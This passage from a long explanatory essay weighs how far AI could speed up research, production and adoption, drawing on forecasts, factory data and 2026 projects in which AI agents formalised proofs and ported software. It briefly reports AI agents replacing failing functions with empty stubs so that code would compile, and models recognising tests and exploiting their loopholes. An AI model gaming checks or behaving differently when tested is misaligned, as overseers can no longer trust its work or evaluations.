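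The size of the limit is unknown. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task for a fixed time, such as making the small language model NanoGPT more efficient to train. Researchers could then see at what group size agents start to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination software raises that size. Fixing the time separates the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Researchers would learn little from the experiment about biology or engineering, where agents would also have to wait for laboratories.

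Trammell still expects automated research to accelerate technology greatly. The argument makes forecasts of when this will happen less reliable, because those forecasts leave out a number that nobody has measured.

### Could physical production speed up too?

If experiments and equipment hold research back, it matters how fast an economy could produce more laboratories and machines. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that AI could speed up physical production as well, though later and more slowly than it speeds up thinking. They call their paper a rough research note and describe three stages:

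- **AI-directed human labour:** AI gives workers detailed instructions and reorganises firms. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and twice as many people do manual work.
- **Robot factories:** robots take over physical work, including making more robots. With current physical technology, the number of robots might double in about a year.
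- **Nanotechnology:** very small machines build things, and doubling takes days or weeks. The comparison is with fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days.

One of the two estimates of the one-year doubling time starts from American manufacturers, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note gives these figures in billions, an obvious slip.) If all that output went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might halve that to about one year.

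The other estimate is of how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people, each earning $40,000 a year, would do so in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years because new factories are expensive and building them quickly costs more, then shorten it again because AI labour would be cheap.

Neither calculation is precise. Davidson and Hadshar conclude in their main text that the initial doubling time is around a year, but an appendix gives a few years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also uses American industrial data and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their first method, so this result does not independently confirm theirs.

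### What fast factories and wartime conversion show

Davidson and Hadshar cite Tesla's Shanghai factory as evidence that firms can build a complex plant in less than a year. Denain and Rivière (2026) report in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that it took eight months from breaking ground to the first trial cars. They think 6 to 9 months is realistic in China when money is not a constraint, but report that equivalent projects elsewhere typically take two years or more.

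The eight months end with trial production, well before a factory reaches full output. They also leave out earlier groundwork, because Tesla was already making the same car in California. The case shows that a firm can copy a known factory quickly if suppliers can provide the machines and parts. An economy that doubled every year would also have to double the output of those suppliers, mines and power stations.

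Davidson and Hadshar also expect robot makers to take over existing factories at first. Governments did this in the Second World War, when car plants switched to military vehicles. Denain and Rivière collected growth rates from before and after several sudden rises in demand. The last column converts the later rate into a doubling time.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after (months) |
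|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 5 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 16 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 |

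On several occasions, output of a single product has doubled in less than a year, even with human workers. But when a car plant switches to tanks, it makes fewer cars, and the number of factories stays the same. Conversion can explain how robot production might start quickly, but it isn't evidence that robots could keep doubling the total number of factories once there were none left to convert. Synthetic rubber is a better comparison because the United States had to build that industry from almost nothing, which took four years even with government money and wartime urgency.

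A shortage of parts could also slow production. Denain and Rivière estimate that firms made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They also estimate that world output of precision reducers, the gears between a robot's motors and joints, would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

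These figures assume that people manage the work and that robots don't help to build robots, so they are a baseline for the early years and don't rule out a later explosion. But they suggest that new robots would do little for laboratories in the first few years after AI had automated research thinking, which is when MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade would begin.

### Would more research output mean more progress?

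In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2025) doubt that more research output would bring a similar increase in progress. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially, but by the measures they cite, progress has not kept up. They call this the production-progress paradox and blame it partly on a system that rewards researchers for publishing a lot. AI makes papers easier to produce, so it could widen the gap.

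They also worry about mistakes by researchers who use AI without understanding it. Their review identified more than 600 papers that used machine learning incorrectly. Even correct use may narrow the focus of research. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites a 2026 paper in Nature by Hao and colleagues, whose title reports that AI tools "expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus". *Could AI slow science?* argues that individual scientists can therefore benefit from AI while science as a whole does not.

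Kapoor and Narayanan agree with MacAskill and Moorhouse that far more researchers now produce progress at roughly the old rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute this mainly to ideas becoming harder to find, in which case a large enough increase in effort overcomes the difficulty. But if institutions are rewarding the wrong work, more effort of the same kind may not help. The 20-fold rise in researchers fits both explanations, and both may be partly true.

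A commenter on *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a forum post about the essay, objected that the essay discusses the AI models of mid-2025, while the company leaders it criticises were talking about much more capable future systems. This is a fair objection to the essay's opening, which quotes the leaders' predictions. A system that could judge which questions mattered and check its own results would not simply add weak papers to the literature. But as long as people award the grants and decide which results to trust, a large increase in output could still overwhelm them.

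In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman compares AI in science to the productivity paradox of the 1970s and 1980s, when computers spread through American offices while productivity grew slowly. American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, so the comparison is better evidence for a delay than for a permanent failure.

### How long new technology takes to spread

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and computers did. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, based on their paper of the same name, describe four stages. Language models are an invention, and a code editor that uses them is an innovation. In early adoption, individuals build simple apps with the editor. In adaptation, people and organisations change how they work. Fast invention doesn't make the later stages equally fast.

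The delay before AI tools are widely used varies, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Medical AI that matches doctors' accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration into hospital routines and staff training. Experts disagree about whether such delays will shrink. Standard economic models also give ambiguous predictions about how AI will spread, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

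The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that the essay is popular largely because people want it to be true, and that it underrates how different superintelligent AI may be from earlier inventions. People's hopes aren't evidence either way. The second point matters because a company that uses AI for its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or small firms to adopt the technology, so discovery could speed up well before the rest of the economy.

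Slow adoption would still weaken the forecast of a century of progress in a decade, even by the forecast's own measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse set the numbers in their equation using total factor productivity, which rises only when firms use a technology. If AI produced a century's worth of designs that nobody had yet built or approved, productivity would rise by much less than a century's worth.

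### What forecasters expected

The 18 per cent figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from a pilot study whose questions were about progress in AI, so it is only indirect evidence about technology as a whole. In that study, described in *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (METR, 2025), the AI evaluation group METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

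They asked how likely it was that, before 2029, AI would advance as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold.

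| Median probability of a threefold speed-up | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no further assumption | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Better AI researchers changed the superforecasters' forecasts a lot but the experts' hardly at all. The experts gave a threefold speed-up a better than even chance only under the stronger condition that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The groups also disagreed about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year, the median superforecaster's probability was below 0.5 per cent and the median expert's was above 18 per cent.

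METR warns that the sample was small and that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts are also from 2025, and forecasters have since had to revise their views of AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Binder notes that AI systems had already begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems by August 2026.

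The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the same panel had raised its estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040. The median expert also predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. These forecasters seem to have been too cautious about what AI could do. That is a reason to distrust the low probabilities in the pilot study, but it doesn't show that they were also too cautious about laboratories, factories or adoption.

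### Decisions that do not speed up

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if technology accelerates, the people and institutions that have to respond may not speed up with it. If the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had happened ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier. For someone whose thinking had not sped up, a tenfold acceleration would be like being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

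Institutions have fixed schedules too. In 2020 the FDA's advisers met to consider the Pfizer vaccine about a month after the company announced its first efficacy result. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one reason for the delay may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. AI could prepare the documents faster, but only officials or legislators could shorten the notice period.

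Safety testing has the same difficulty. If regulators need six months to evaluate a new technology, and technology advances ten times as fast as before, it will make what used to be five years of progress during the evaluation. AI could run many of the tests, but some harms take months to appear. Faster testing also would not solve a problem that Bengio and colleagues report: testing AI systems before release has become harder, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

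A government could require developers to wait for test results before releasing a system. MacAskill and Moorhouse support such a rule partly because it would slow the fastest period of change. They think it would probably need international agreement, because otherwise countries without the rule would gain an advantage. Regulators could also save time by preparing early, as CEPI plans to do for vaccines. They could decide which tests a system must pass, who will run them and which results would stop a release.

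## What have AI-run research projects shown so far?

In 2026 several companies gave large projects to teams of AI agents, which are AI models that can write and run code for hours or days with little help. The fastest teams took days or weeks to finish jobs that specialists had expected to take a year or more. In each of the four well-documented cases, the agents translated existing work, either a known mathematical proof or a working program.

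| Project | Time taken | People in charge | Agents at once | Estimated time without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 11 days | One researcher, with a small team | Dozens | Years |
| Computer-checked classification of finite simple groups (Axiom Math) | 24 days | The company's engineers and mathematicians | Dozens | – |
| Moving Bun to the programming language Rust | 11 days | One engineer | Up to 64 | Three engineers for about a year |
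| Moving GitHub's Copilot agent software to Rust | 14.5 weeks | One engineer, backed by a team | – | A team for one to two years |

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians leave out steps their readers will find obvious, but Lean needs all of them, along with every earlier result the proof relies on.

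Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, began a community project to formalise it in 2024. He holds a five-year grant for the work, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In August 2026 agents running on Anthropic's model Claude completed a formal proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

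Five years is 166 times as long as 11 days. But the five years were only a plan, and only for part of the work, because the grant aimed to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians already knew in the 1980s.

The 11-day figure also excludes some of the work. Anthropic reports that several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. About 7 per cent of the final proof, not counting boilerplate, came from those attempts. The agents also built on Lean's main library of proofs and adapted 106 files from two other projects, one of them Buzzard's.

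The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University had built. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory involved, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could pick an unproved statement from the tree and work on it. Other agents could use that statement in their own proofs before it was proved, much as the engineers on Polaris could work separately once the Navy had fixed the interfaces. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

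Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a project in which people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the AI agents to finish a particular theorem soon. The agents' forecasts were too cautious. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part, but the agents finished it that evening.

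### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and their classification is a complete list. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the start-up's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. They divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

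Earlier teams took far longer to formalise much less mathematics. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (2013) describes how Georges Gonthier and colleagues spent six years formalising just one step in the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, a 1963 result about groups with an odd number of elements. Axiom formalised the whole classification in about a ninetieth of that time. Thomas Hales and his collaborators needed about 11 years to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. Part of the difference is that Gonthier's team had to build much of the basic algebra first, while by 2026 Lean's users had a large shared library.

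Axiom's agents also had to do some new mathematics. They found 34 places where the published argument needed more than a minor correction. The most serious problem was that a 1986 proof of one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, relied on a false claim. Huxiu reports that Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that closed the gap.

Smaller projects of this kind can be cheap. Urban, a computer scientist in Prague and Gothenburg, used an AI model to formalise much of a 241-page topology textbook. Most of the work, about 130,000 lines, took two weeks around New Year 2026 and cost about $100 in subscription fees.

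### Two large software ports

Bun is a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing it. He describes the port in a post for Bun (2026).

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and then tested them on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the new code, two others looked for faults and a fourth made corrections. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began undoing one another's work with version-control commands, so Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies of the code.

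Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives approximate times for the main stages. The agents translated all 535,496 lines in two days, but none of the new code worked yet. They then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors in 12 hours and spent about five days getting the tests to pass. Writing the code therefore took less than a fifth of the 11 days. The AI would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

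Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which gives a speed-up factor of 33. But the 11 days end on 14 May, when he merged the new code into the main version of Bun, before he was confident enough to release it. According to *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen), he announced on 24 June that the release would be on 7 July, then missed that date and several others. Bun (2026) released the Rust version on 20 August.

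| Clock starts | Clock stops | Days | Speed-up factor against one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the port, 3 May | Merge, 14 May | 11 | 33 |
| Start of the port, 3 May | Public release, 20 August | 109 | 3.3 |

The lower factor is probably too low. Bun's developers also used the summer to add features and fix older bugs, and a manual port would have needed testing before release too.

GitHub, the code-hosting company, moved the software that runs its Copilot agent to Rust more gradually. The changes came in 128 batches over 14.5 weeks, and people reviewed them while GitHub's engineers kept releasing new versions, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The move put more than 800,000 lines of Rust into production. GitHub's own account, Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), says that a rewrite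 of this size was not affordable before AI agents.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the engineer who led GitHub's port estimated it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. That implies a speed-up of 3.6 to 7.2 times. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, questions headlines that credited the port to one engineer and $120,000. The $120,000 paid only for the AI, and other people reviewed the code.

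### Why these projects suited AI

All four projects had a fixed goal, few people in charge and an automatic check. The historical programmes also had clear tests, and several had a single leader, but they often funded rival solutions in parallel, as OSRD and the Manhattan Project did, because nobody knew which would work. The AI agents mostly divided one known solution into pieces and worked on them at the same time.

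The projects also had unusually strong groundwork, because a complete solution to each problem already existed. Mathematicians had proved both theorems, and both programs already ran. Bun had a test suite that made over a million checks and did not depend on the programming language. Gergely thinks repeating the port requires such a suite, an engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work.

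The agents could sometimes pass a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty ones. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it. Formal proofs are harder to fake, because Lean rejects a proof with a missing step. But people still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted to prove.

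These four cases are a selection of successes, like the entries on Collison's list. Companies that sell or use AI chose which projects to publicise, and nobody knows how many similar ones failed.

### New results in mathematics

Buzzard says that mathematicians learn nothing new about mathematics from the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They do learn something new from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved it with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for a person to check. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean said it had run the code and had full confidence in the result, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

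The 167 years since 1859 can't be used as a baseline for calculating how much AI sped up the proof, because mathematicians did not work on the problem continuously and much of the mathematics they needed came later. But the proof is strong evidence that people don't have to supply the new ideas in research, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer. Checking the proof was also fast, whereas reviewers spent months on Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and found a gap that took him a year to repair.

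On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations that physicists use to describe fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November. They had checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version.

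The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said that Balaban's programme was very complicated but had no obvious obstacles. He believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If so, the proof was delayed by about 30 years because too few people had the right skills. Witten guesses that a solution to the other half of the problem is still far off, because there is no comparable earlier work to build on.

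### More code than finished software

Studies of ordinary software development show much smaller gains than the ports. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is evidence of higher output, but a pull request is only a step towards a product, and developers who have to produce more of them can split their work into smaller pieces.

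Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

So most of the gain disappeared between writing code and releasing it. Suppose a release takes 10 weeks, with 3.6 spent on coding and 6.4 on deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the release takes 1.3 + 6.4 = 7.7 weeks, and a team can make 30 per cent more releases a year. The two figures therefore fit a process in which coding takes about a third of the time. More of the gain disappears after release, because AI does not increase the number of people who want the software.

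Bun had a similar problem after the port. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) counted 1,277 open pull requests from the project's AI bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day. By mid-August, Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests in the whole project. Some may be duplicates or not worth merging, but a person or a program has to sort them before users benefit from the rest.

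### Protein design and automated laboratories

Researchers in laboratory science have to make things and measure them, because they have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins with some help from specialised models. Laboratory tests found evidence that some designs bound to each of the five chosen targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

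If each design independently has an 11 per cent chance of binding, a laboratory has to test 26 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds. It can test them all at once, so a low success rate adds more to the expense than to the time. But binding is an early step. A useful drug also has to reach the right part of the body, have the intended effect and be safe.

Automated laboratories can run many tests in parallel. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which the model GPT-5 chose recipes for making proteins outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested them. The experiment covered more than 36,000 recipes in six rounds and cut the cost of production by 40 per cent. The rounds had to run one after another, because the model used the results of each round to plan the next.

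Automation is less useful when its analysis of the results is wrong. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that a robotic laboratory in California had made 41 new materials in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had made none. It pointed to errors in the automated analysis of X-ray measurements and argued that many of the products were already known. The robots worked quickly, but it took people months to find out that the main claim was doubtful.

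### AI-designed drugs in trials

Rentosertib, a treatment for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is one of the best-documented drugs developed with AI. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule.

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Search for a target begins | About mid-2019 |
| Insilico chooses the molecule | February 2021 |
| Phase 1 trial begins | February 2022 |
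| First patient in the phase 2a trial | Mid-2023 |
| First phase 2a results | November 2024 |
| Full publication | June 2025 |

Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) puts the usual time at about 54 months, so Insilico was about three times as fast at this stage. The next stages, up to the first phase 2a results, took another 45 months. If the early work had taken the usual 54 months, the whole period would have been 99 months instead of 63, so Insilico was about 1.6 times as fast overall.

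In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. This is promising, but each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that began with computer models of how molecules bind, has gone further in clinical testing. Its owner, Takeda, started phase 3 trials in late 2023 and announced positive results in December 2025. These final trials took about two years, longer than Insilico needed to find its target and molecule.

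AI might save more time by reducing the number of failures. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 21 of 24 such drugs had succeeded in phase 1, well above the industry's average. About 40 per cent succeeded in phase 2, close to the average, but that figure is based on only ten drugs. So far, these results suggest that AI has made it easier to find molecules that people can safely take, but not yet to predict which ones will treat disease effectively.

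### The Genesis Mission

The US government's Genesis Mission is meant to speed up many fields at once. President Trump's order of 24 November 2025 told the Department of Energy to connect federal supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories in one platform. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to demonstrate a first version of the platform on at least one of them.

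The early results were mostly preparation. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million in funding and agreements with 24 organisations, including the main AI companies. In February 2026 it published a list of 26 challenges in areas such as fusion, nuclear power and new materials.

Funding, agreements and lists are inputs, so they cannot show whether research has become faster. The department's goal of doubling productivity will also be hard to check unless it records how long comparable projects took before the programme began.
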